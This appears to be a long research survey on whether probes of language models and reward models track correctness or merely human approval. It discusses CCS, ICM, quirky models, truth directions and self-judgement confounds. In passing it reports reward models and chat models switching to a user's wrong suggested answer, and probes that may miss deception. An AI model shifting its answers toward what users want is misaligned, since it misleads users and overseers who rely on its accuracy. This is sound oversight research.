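Farquhar and colleagues first had Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others, and fitted the CCS probe 50 times from different random starting points. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing, while many of the probes identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy. Two standard clustering methods also grouped the prompts by the added word instead of by whether the review was positive or negative.

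Such words are unlikely in real data, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included her opinion of the review, positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and in T5, another language model. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions needed several repetitions, so the effect depends on the model as well as the method.

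The third experiment is the most relevant to graders. The model had to identify which of fourteen topics a short text was about, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla learned to give Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on the other topics. They differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. A researcher who could check only the other thirteen topics would have found both kinds of probe accurate.

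In this experiment, clustering methods mostly tracked the true topic, as did all the methods in the instruction-trained version of T5. Farquhar and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the name "Alice's opinion", because in the film-review experiment a probe could have succeeded by detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

Later researchers tried to remove the distraction before searching. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and subtracts each group's average, which removes differences like "Banana" versus "Shed". It also notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. This method suits distractions that divide the examples into visible groups. Approval and correctness agree on most examples, so they may not produce such groups.

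### A coherent grader passes the same checks

One reply to these results is to add more rules. A feature for a random word such as "Banana" would probably fail a test involving "and", "or" and "implies", but a grader with coherent beliefs would pass it even if some of those beliefs were false. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia can also believe, without contradiction, that the capital has an opera house, lies on the coast and is not Canberra. Consistency requires only that the verdicts could all be true together. Ten unrelated yes-or-no claims have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consistent sets of answers, and only one set is entirely right.

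Mathematics is a partial exception, because a false equation eventually conflicts with the rules of arithmetic. Anyone who accepts that 17 × 23 = 401 must reject at least one of 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51 and 340 + 51 = 391 to stay consistent. Enough such checks would determine the right answer, but the researcher would have done the multiplication in the process. Similarly, checking all the relevant consequences of a long proof would amount to verifying it.

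People can be consistent and wrong in practice too. In an experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), five annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which was more likely to be the man's. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60 percent were right on the test pairs and 53.8 percent on the training pairs. A feature that reproduced these labels would pass the consistency check but do little better than chance.

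Farquhar and colleagues expect the same difficulty to affect future methods with stricter rules, because a capable language model can simulate other people's beliefs. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe helps a model predict text from the internet. In a post about the paper, *Discussion* (2023), they estimated a probability of over 95 percent that CCS would not directly help with AI alignment, and 70 percent that consistency methods in general would not.

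If a network contains only a few features that behave like truth, researchers could list them all and pick the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Three questions would be enough to pick from eight candidates if each question ruled out half of those remaining. But somebody has to know the answers, so this method cannot separate two candidates that differ only on questions nobody can answer. In a reward model, one of the candidates is likely to be approval.

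### When graders contradict themselves

The argument from coherent graders is weaker for the people who supply preference data, because people contradict themselves, especially when a question's wording changes or when they judge two answers weeks apart. If graders accept both a confident claim and its equally confident denial, a feature that tracks their approval should have high values for both statements, while a feature that tracks correctness should have a high value for one and a low value for the other. A researcher can use such a pair to test which name fits the feature better without knowing which statement is true.

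Suppose a researcher finds 12 such pairs, and a feature has one high and one low value on 11 of them. Suppose also that a feature follows the pattern its true name predicts on 90 percent of pairs and the other pattern on the rest. The likelihood ratio favouring "correctness" over "approval by these graders" is then 9¹¹ / 9 = 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. This would be strong evidence against the second name, and nobody would need to judge any of the statements to get it.

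That result would not count against the name "approval by a more consistent grader", meaning one who makes the same mistakes about the world but never accepts both a claim and its denial. This name predicts the same pattern as correctness on all 12 pairs. It is also more plausible than it sounds, because training on many graders can remove contradictions from their combined verdicts. Suppose half of the graders accept a claim and reject its denial, while the other half do the opposite. Average approval is then 0.5 for each statement, and the two averages add up to 1, as consistency requires. Contradictions survive averaging only when graders lean the same way. If 80 percent of graders accept whichever version they see, both averages are 0.8 and add up to 1.6, so the contradiction remains.

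The Bradley-Terry formula removes another kind of contradiction. Graders may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40. A reward model gives each answer one number, so its scores can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. It fits these preferences best by scoring all three answers equally. Any such model would therefore pass a test for cycles in its scores, whatever the scores measured.

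Checks that compare different prompts are more informative. A researcher can ask the same question twice, with the user suggesting a different answer each time. The right answer stays the same, so a correctness feature should rank the answers in the same order both times. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often changed their ranking to agree with a user's wrong suggestion. This check would reveal such changes even on questions that nobody can answer.

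### Labels that predict one another

The CCS loss looks at each question separately. Wen and colleagues instead developed a method that considers all the labels in a dataset together, called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that a language model finds easy to predict from one another, and then trains the model on those labels. The score of a set of labels is:

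U = α × Σ log P(label i | example i and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum measures what Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. Given many solutions labelled by whether their arithmetic is right, the model can use the pattern to predict the next label confidently. It can't do this if the labels are random. For three labels, each predicted with a probability of 0.9, the sum is 3 × ln 0.9, or about −0.32. At a probability of 0.5, the sum is −2.08. With α at its usual starting value of 50, the first set scores about 88 points higher than the second.

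The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right. Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method starts with about eight random ones and proceeds step by step:

1. It picks an example and gives it the label the model finds most probable in view of the labels so far.
2. It looks for contradictions with existing labels and changes whichever labels give the best score.
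3. It keeps the result if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it usually goes back, but sometimes keeps the change early in the search to avoid getting stuck.

The results were much better than those of CCS. The table gives accuracy for Llama models on four tasks:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
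| Recognizing common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Identifying the blog post by a man | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The supplied labels were correct answers in three of the tasks and single human judgements in the task about helpful and harmless answers. In the blog task, ICM did far better than the human annotators, which is the best evidence that a method based on coherence can extract an ability that people lack. But someone still had to know who wrote the blog posts to show that it had worked.

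On the helpfulness task, by contrast, the answer key was the majority vote of four people, so an accuracy of 68 percent measures how well the model predicted approval. "Accuracy" therefore refers to correctness in one row of the table and approval in another, and ICM improved both. The method evidently finds whichever concept the prompt suggests, provided the model already has it.

Wen and colleagues also tested this limit. They built pairs of poems and labeled the one that mentioned the sun as better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The sun-based labels were coherent, but another coherent set was more natural to the model. If "what an expert reviewer would accept" is more natural to a model than "what is true", the same method would find the reviewer's verdicts.

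Logic also matters less to ICM than its name suggests. Without the rule against contradictions, ICM did only moderately worse on misconceptions. On the helpfulness task, it nearly always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. ICM's results come mostly from making labels predictable, and the rules mainly prevent it from labeling everything the same way.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods can succeed. It proves that optimizing coherence is equivalent to preferring labels with a short description, where the pretrained model determines the length. The guarantee holds when the model is already a good approximation of the process that produced the data. The method therefore relies on a version of the simplicity argument. If the pretrained model gives higher probability to labels that match what people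 believe, those labels will have shorter descriptions, and the method will favour them.

### A reward model trained without graders

Wen and colleagues used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers with a pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4, and trained a reward model on those labels. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on human labels of the quality that Anthropic used for its products. They then trained an assistant with each reward model for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

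A third reward model, based on Claude Opus 4, gave the two assistants about the same average score. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for those two subjects, where answers are more clearly right or wrong. The comparison can't show which assistant was correct more often, because a reward model's scores may reflect approval.

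A reward model of this kind would still be worth examining, because no human grader compared its training pairs. Its features therefore can't have learned particular annotators' habits from those comparisons, though they could have learned them from the pretraining text, which people wrote. People also wrote the instruction to prefer answers that are "helpful, harmless, and honest", and honesty is only one of the three.

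### Stress tests from 2026

Benchmarks may overstate how well these methods work, because truth is often the most noticeable difference between the examples. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built less favorable tests for Llama 3.1 language models. The methods they tested included CCS and a variant of ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly labels examples using the model's own previous labels.

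The model had to tell a right solution from a wrong one for each school mathematics problem. The researchers marked one solution in each pair, chosen at random, with an irrelevant feature. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense changed it by less than two. When the prompt instead stated that a character agreed with the marked solution, most methods lost more than ten points. Agreement also proved the hardest property to remove from real reward models.

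A second test used statements by politicians, each with one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning. The two labels were unrelated. When the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, nearly all the methods still sorted them mainly by political leaning. Only methods that combine many simple probes avoided this, and they didn't solve the other problems reliably.

Methods of this kind can also give confident answers where no right answer exists. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer, and measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the mathematics. A method equally confident about both would get 50 percent. Every method without access to the labels stayed below 60 percent, even though some ranked right solutions above wrong ones with an AUROC over 0.8.

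Rare faults also caused problems. The researchers trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, 99 or 100 percent of which were safe, and then tested whether they could detect malicious ones. No method trained on these sequences exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A developer looking for a rare hidden flaw in programs would have similar data.

In these tests, Canavan and colleagues did not run the full ICM method or train models on the labels it produces, and they admit that mixing mathematics with political opinions is artificial. These gaps do not undo their main warning that people would use such methods where they have no answer key, and so would see no sign if a method had found agreement or political leaning instead of truth.

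### Solutions that agree with themselves

Reward models may themselves respond to consistency, so "consistency" is another possible name for a feature that might be called "correctness". In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models for mathematics that were trained on labels of right and wrong solutions, not on human preferences. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The researchers then removed the problem or replaced it with a different one, and had the reward model choose again.

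| What the reward model read | Weak language model, best of 8 | Strong language model, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no selection) | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Problem and solutions | 35.2% | 66.5% |
| Solutions only | 32.2% | 66.1% |
| Solutions and the wrong problem | 24.0% | 65.4% |

The figures are average accuracies on four sets of problems, with a different reward model in each column. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it follows from the problem. The third row supports this conclusion. With the weak language model, the reward model kept about 70 percent of its benefit without access to the problem. Something similar must have happened in the reading-comprehension study whose reward model was not given the story.

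The last row is weaker evidence. A perfect judge of correctness that read the wrong problem would find every solution wrong and have no basis for choosing among them. The same is true of the paper's finding that changing the numbers in a problem altered the scores more than removing the problem did. A solution to the original problem is wrong once the numbers change. Solutions also usually repeat the numbers they use, so a reader can find many arithmetic errors without seeing the problem.

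A solution that copies a number wrongly from the problem but makes no other mistake is internally consistent but incorrect. If the problem gives 50 grams of water and the solution calculates correctly with 60, a feature for internal consistency would have a high value and a correctness feature a low one. Anyone who can compare two numbers can create such cases, even for calculations they couldn't do themselves.

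### Thermometers without a standard

Scientists once faced a similar problem with temperature. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed a thermometer they could already trust. The philosopher Hasok Chang, in *Inventing Temperature*, calls this the problem of nomic measurement. All the thermometers agreed by definition at the freezing and boiling points of water, but in between, their readings depended on the liquid inside. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, when a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26.

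In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to reject some thermometers without a trusted one to check them against. He compared instruments of the same type that differed in some detail. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C.

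Regnault assumed that a thing has only one temperature at a time. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one is wrong, and one can tell this without knowing the true temperature. He could also keep both thermometers at the same temperature while he changed the glass.

Researchers can run a similar check with probes by fitting several to the verdicts of different groups of graders, or to different layers of a reward model, and applying them all to the same answers. If two probes agree on school mathematics but rank research proofs differently, researchers can tell, without anyone judging the proofs, that at least one of the probes isn't measuring correctness there.

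Regnault's air thermometers agreed with each other, but further notes from NYU point out that he didn't show that air expands evenly with temperature. The thermometers would still have agreed if they had all shared the same error. His comparisons also went only to about 340°C. Probes are more likely than thermometers to share errors because their labels come from people with similar training and blind spots, whereas the expansion of air doesn't depend on what anyone believes about its temperature.

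## Whether a feature that works across subjects tracks correctness

Probes that agree may share an error, so researchers also use a more demanding test. They fit a probe on one subject and apply it unchanged to another. If the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones, it *transfers*.

If a feature works across subjects, that supports naming it "correctness", because most shortcuts work in only one subject. A boxed final answer marks a finished solution in school mathematics but means nothing in an essay on the French Revolution. Few shortcuts could separate right answers from wrong ones in geography, vocabulary, arithmetic and film alike.

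This reasoning rules out a rival name only if the rival relates to correctness differently in different subjects. It would rule out "length" if right answers were long in one subject and short in another. But "approval" might survive, because competent graders mostly approve of right answers in every subject they can judge.

### Cities, Spanish words and "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied whether a probe fitted on one topic would work on another. They used Llama 2 language models and simple, undisputed statements about topics such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger.

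Earlier probes had failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that such probes may detect a close association between two words, such as "Paris" and "France", as well as truth. An invented network with one activation entry for each property shows the effect:

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
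| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

A difference-of-means probe fitted on the two statements without "not" is (2, 2). It scores both statements with "not" at 0, so it doesn't separate the true one from the false one. If the association entry were twice as large, the probe would be (2, 4) and would rank the false statement with "not" above the true one. Fitting on all four statements gives (2, 0), which measures only truth.

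The remedy also worked in real models. A probe fitted on statements about cities and their negations classified negated Spanish translations with accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 in two sizes of Llama 2. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later checked whether wording could explain this. A classifier that used only words and short phrases, fitted and tested on the same statements, scored 0.50, so the probes relied on something the wording alone doesn't reveal.

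Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed that language models have two relevant directions. One separates true from false whether or not the sentence contains "not", and the other reverses when "not" appears. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the relative prominence of the two directions depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted on plain city statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning that it scored the false statement higher in almost every pair of one true and one false statement. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated statements. The two directions were about equally prominent at layer 12, which Bürger et al. had examined.

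Marks and Tegmark could separate truth from association because anyone can write a true sentence with a weak association and a false one with a strong association. Separating truth from approval in the same way would require statements that are true but rejected by informed people, or false but accepted by them. The statements about cities and Spanish words include none of these, so a feature that works on both sets fits the name "what informed people accept" as well as it fits "true".

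*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used statements whose truth and plausibility differ. It gave language models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As pre-training went on, the models switched back and forth between following what was true and what sounded true. The experiment measured the models' answers rather than a probe's, but it shows that models can generalize either way from obvious examples.

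### From easy questions to hard ones

A developer who wants to assess answers that the evaluator can't check needs a feature to transfer from easy questions to hard ones more than between subjects. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built language models to test this kind of transfer. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. (This Alice is unrelated to the opinionated expert in the film-review experiment.) When checking addition, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. When judging whether a review is positive, it looks only for words from a list of positive words. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve such tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

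They fitted probes only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset. On those questions, "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" are the same, so a probe could learn either. They then applied the probes to Bob's hard questions, where the two differ. To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's the probe recovered:

Gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − AUROC of the floor) / (AUROC of the ceiling − AUROC of the floor)

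The floor, a probe fitted to Bob's mistakes, averaged 0.53, and the ceiling, a probe fitted to the right answers in Alice's prompts, averaged 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap, although it had seen no hard questions and none of Bob's. When the test questions were no harder than those used for fitting, the best method recovered 89 percent of the gap. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the test on recurrent networks, which read text while updating a fixed-size memory, and reported AUROCs above 0.70 on Bob's hard questions.

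This is the best evidence that a probe fitted where people can check the answers may keep tracking the truth where the model's output doesn't. But the result depended on the layer. Probes in the middle layers mostly still gave the right answer in Bob's prompts, while some in later layers switched to Bob's answer. Huo and colleagues probed reward models for correctness, and Fein and colleagues tried to separate correctness from agreement. Both used the final layer, where a probe may be more likely to reproduce the model's output.

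Quirky models also differ from reward models in a way that favours the probes. Mallen and colleagues trained each model to give the right answers to hard questions in Alice's prompts, so training directly pushed the network to work them out. In ordinary preference training, nobody supplies right answers to questions that the graders can't judge. The network can compute those answers only if it learned how from its earlier training on text, or if it generalizes to answers more accurate than its labels.

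Researchers study the second possibility under the name *weak-to-strong generalization*, after a 2023 paper from OpenAI whose measure Mallen and colleagues adapted. They fine-tune a capable model on labels that contain errors and test whether the model becomes more accurate than the labels. A reward model trained on labels from fallible graders is an example. Whether it does depends on whether the network can learn the pattern in the errors, as in the theorem about learnable mistakes. The quirky models readily learned Bob's rule for sentiment but hardly learned his mistakes about who wrote which book, where the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64.

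The extent of the retraining has a smaller effect. Mallen and colleagues made most of the quirky models with a method that changes the network only slightly. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the best probe's share of the gap fell from 76 to 69 percent.

### Directions that are general and directions that are not

By 2026, researchers had found both strong transfer and near-total failure to transfer, sometimes in the same model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested correctness probes in eleven language models. The probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on a set of questions about common misconceptions. A probe fitted on one set of questions scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on another, but fitting one probe on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-trained models with at least a billion parameters.

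*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) explains such results by proposing that a network contains many truth directions. Some work in almost every domain, some in a few, and some in only one. A probe fitted on a single domain finds a mixture of these directions, so it may fail in other domains even though a general direction exists.

They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. A probe fitted on any one kind worked well on the other four, even though "A triangle has three sides" has little in common with "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". This transfer is weaker evidence for truth than the variety of statements suggests, because a direction for "what most people would accept" should transfer across all five kinds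 at least as well as a direction for truth. Even the ethical statements count as true if they describe behaviour that people generally recognize as ethical, so their labels record a consensus.

The probes failed to transfer to cases where the answer the user would approve of differed from the one the model believed. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They matched cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own. Probes fitted on the other kinds of statement distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.55. Chat training seems to contribute to the failure. In the version of the model without that training, probes fitted on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on these cases, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

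A probe fitted on all the domains together, including the cases of agreement, worked well on every one. But the researchers needed labels from each domain to fit it, so this result doesn't show that a probe would work in a domain where nobody can supply labels. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss a new kind of deception.

They also found a formula that predicts transfer almost perfectly. For two probe directions, w_A and w_B, it is:

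similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / (√(w_A · Σw_A) × √(w_B · Σw_B))

Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Probes along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first entry and 1 along the second, the probes' similarity by this measure is 99/101, or 0.98, because both outputs depend mostly on the first entry. This measure explained 98 percent of the differences in transfer, while ordinary similarity of direction explained 56 percent. A correctness probe and an approval probe could therefore point in quite different directions and still rank nearly all the test answers the same way.

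Difficulty also limits transfer, even among tasks far easier than a research proof. Poulis and colleagues used probes to test whether exactly two cities in a list are in a given country. A probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information that the first probe didn't detect. In arithmetic, probes fitted on problems with two operations had AUROCs below 0.65 on problems with three. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt made the probe for simple facts almost perpendicular to the one fitted without it.

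In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) add that the labels may not match what the network has learned. A person can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for calling it true or false. A probe with only two categories must still put the statement in one of them. Across 16 models, they found that common probes did not provide a reliable direction that transferred.

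### Why a general direction might exist

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation of how a general direction could arise. They trained a small artificial network on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. After several true statements, the network can predict the next one better if it represents whether the text is reliable. The network first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false.

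This mechanism would produce a direction that works across subjects, since an encyclopedia tends to be reliable on all of them. It would also do so if widely accepted errors appeared in texts alongside accepted truths. The network would then learn to recognize what reliable-sounding sources assert, including their mistakes.

Role-playing experiments offer some evidence that a truth direction tracks more than what the current speaker would endorse. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate historical figures, then used truth probes on claims that those people would have accepted but that are now known to be false. For Charles Darwin, one such claim was that a luminous aether carries light waves. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training raised the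 scores of these claims by only 0.05, although the model played the characters convincingly.

After training, though, these once-popular errors scored 0.43 on that scale, so most of their distance from 0 must have been there before any role-play. This would make sense if the probe partly measures how plausible a claim sounds, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that it may track coherence or likelihood. Modern consensus agrees with the labels on every claim they used, so the experiment separates truth from Darwin's approval but not from modern consensus.

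### Four kinds of answer

To learn whether a probe that works across subjects tracks correctness or something else, researchers need answers on which the two differ. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used answers on which correctness differed from the model's own opinion of its answer. The study covered four language models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters and two subjects, mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a film character.

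1. The model answered each question eight times. Lu kept the questions that received at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each at random.
2. Lu recorded the activations at the last token of each answer.
3. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct, with "Yes" and "No" as the only options.
4. Lu kept a pair if the model was fairly sure both times, meaning that the probability of "Yes" was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7.

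This gives four groups, or cells. The last column shows their sizes for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics:

| Cell | Answer | Model's later judgement | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | 2,139 |
| B | right | wrong | 168 |
| C | wrong | right | 1,719 |
| D | wrong | wrong | 588 |

With μ for the average activations in a cell, Lu calculated three directions:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

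W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

The mixed direction, W_mix, compares right answers that the model endorsed with wrong answers that it rejected, so it can't separate correctness from self-judgement. The self-judgement direction, W_meta, compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the correctness direction, W_truth, compares right with wrong answers while holding self-judgement fixed. W_mix is the sum of W_meta and W_truth.

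Suppose activations have two entries. Self-judgement adds 2 or −2 to the first, and correctness adds 1 or −1 to the second. The cell averages are A = (2, 1), B = (−2, 1), C = (2, −1) and D = (−2, −1), so W_mix = (4, 2), W_meta = (4, 0) and W_truth = (0, 2). On the mixed direction, B has a reading of −6 and C has a reading of 6. The mixed direction therefore ranks a wrong answer with positive self-judgement above a right answer with negative self-judgement, because self-judgement affects the activations more than correctness does.

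B and C are the conflict cells. A direction that tracks correctness should rank B above C, while one that tracks self-judgement should rank C higher. Lu fitted the directions in one subject and tested them on the conflict cells of the other, averaging over the middle and later layers. The table also includes a control direction, calculated without self-judgement by subtracting the average for all wrong answers from the average for all right ones.

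| Model | Fitted on | Tested on | W_meta: C above B | W_truth: B above C | Control: C above B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films | Mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics | Films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
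| Qwen2.5-14B | Films | Mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight cases, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored between 0.167 and 0.441, so it mostly ranked the conflict answers in the wrong order. The control result is more troubling for the usual method of naming a probe. Lu fitted the control probe on correctness labels alone, as most researchers would, but on the conflict cells it tracked the model's own judgement almost as closely as the self-judgement direction did.

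The cell sizes help explain the control. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93 percent of its right answers and 75 percent of its wrong ones, so any direction that separates right from wrong answers in such data will also partly track the model's judgement of its own answers.

Lu also applied the directions, without refitting them, to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and to TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In all 16 combinations of model, source subject and test, the self-judgement direction scored above 0.5 (0.544 to 0.823) and the correctness direction scored below 0.5 (0.206 to 0.487).

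Several simpler explanations failed to account for the gap between the two directions. In the main comparison between mathematics and films, the gap remained when Lu corrected for each answer's length and its probability under the model, matched conflict answers by length, or estimated the directions from differences between two answers to the same question. Shuffled labels and random directions did not reproduce it. On the other two tests, the gap also remained when Lu replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y, although two of the models then rejected only 13 and 4 right answers on MMLU, too few for a firm conclusion. Correcting for answer probability and option letter removed the gap in one of the 16 combinations.

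*Not One Belief* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversation. It fitted a correctness probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answer, then applied the same probe, without refitting, after the user replied. The probe's reading tracked the answer the model kept.

### What the conflict cells leave out

The conflict cells contain only answers that the model misjudged. Suppose a probe reads the model's best estimate of whether an answer is right, and the model says "Yes" when that estimate is above one half and "No" otherwise. Then every wrong answer in C has a higher estimate than every right answer in B, so the probe's AUROC for correctness on these cells is exactly 0.

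A probe that scores below 0.5 on the conflict cells might still be a good guide to correctness overall, because the low score shows only that the probe errs on the same answers as the model. If half of 1,000 answers are right and the model classifies 90 percent of each half correctly, a probe that reads the model's classification has an AUROC of 0.9 over all the answers, but 0 on the 100 that the model misclassified.

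To score above 0.5, a direction must carry information about correctness that the model's later judgement failed to use. That is a demanding standard, but people who look inside a network for knowledge it doesn't express are hoping to find such information. Lu found one example within a single subject, where the correctness direction for Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics scored 0.693 on held-out conflict answers. The correctness direction scored below 0.5 in the other seven combinations of model and subject.

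The sample also makes self-judgement look less reliable than it usually is, because Lu kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Going by the published cell sizes, the models judged between 55 and 75 percent of these answers correctly. Lu notes that the sample doesn't show how common conflicts are in ordinary use.

A further analysis used all four cells and compared answers to the same question. It estimated, in standard deviations, how much each transferred direction's reading depends on correctness and on self-judgement, with each coded as 1 or −1. For the correctness direction, the coefficients were 0.10 to 0.23 for correctness and 0.35 to 0.69 for self-judgement. By these estimates, right answers scored higher on average than wrong ones with the same self-judgement in all eight transfers, though only barely in one.

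For Qwen2.5-7B, with directions fitted on mathematics and tested on films, the coefficients are 0.17 for correctness and 0.42 for self-judgement. Moving from a wrong answer in C to a right one in B adds 2 × 0.17 for correctness and subtracts 2 × 0.42 for self-judgement, so the reading falls by 0.5. The low AUROC comes from the larger effect of self-judgement, not from a lack of information about correctness.

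This doesn't establish W_truth as a separate correctness direction. The self-judgement direction carried about as much information about correctness as W_truth did, with coefficients of 0.11 to 0.27. The signal that transferred best was close to "the model would stand by this answer", which is partly a guide to whether the answer is right. Lu adds that this signal might reflect familiarity, fluency or commitment. The study also used only differences between average activations, so a nonlinear probe might find more.

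### Graders in place of the model's own judgement

No one has yet applied Lu's design to a reward model, using graders' verdicts in place of the model's self-judgement, but there are good reasons to expect approval to transfer across subjects. The last layer of an ordinary reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, r = w · h, and training adjusts those weights to predict approval in all the subjects at once. If the model predicts approval well, the direction w separates approved from rejected answers in mathematics, history and cooking. Wherever the graders are competent, w will also separate right answers from wrong ones, so someone who tested it only there could call it a general correctness feature.

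Correctness may be harder to represent in a general way than approval. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable in earlier layers for simple facts than for arithmetic, which suggests that the network works it out differently in each case. Suppose, for illustration, that a correctness feature has a 60 percent chance of transferring across ten subjects and an approval feature has a 90 percent chance. Successful transfer would then multiply the odds of correctness over approval by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, which slightly favours approval. It would still be strong evidence against names such as "boxed answer" that work in only one subject.

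A more informative test would be to fit a direction in subjects where the graders are reliable, then apply it to answers they misjudged in another subject. This would be fairer than Lu's test in one respect, because the conflict cells would contain the graders' errors rather than the network's own, and a reward model built on a language model trained on broad text may encode facts that its graders didn't know.

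A feature that tracks the network's own estimate of correctness could then do well on the answers that the graders mislabeled. If that estimate were right for 70 percent of the right answers they rejected and 70 percent of the wrong answers they accepted, a probe that read it as a yes or no would have an AUROC of 0.7. A probe that perfectly predicted the graders' approval would score 0. A developer could use the first probe to find mistakes that the graders missed, but it would not flag a faulty proof that the network also rated as correct.

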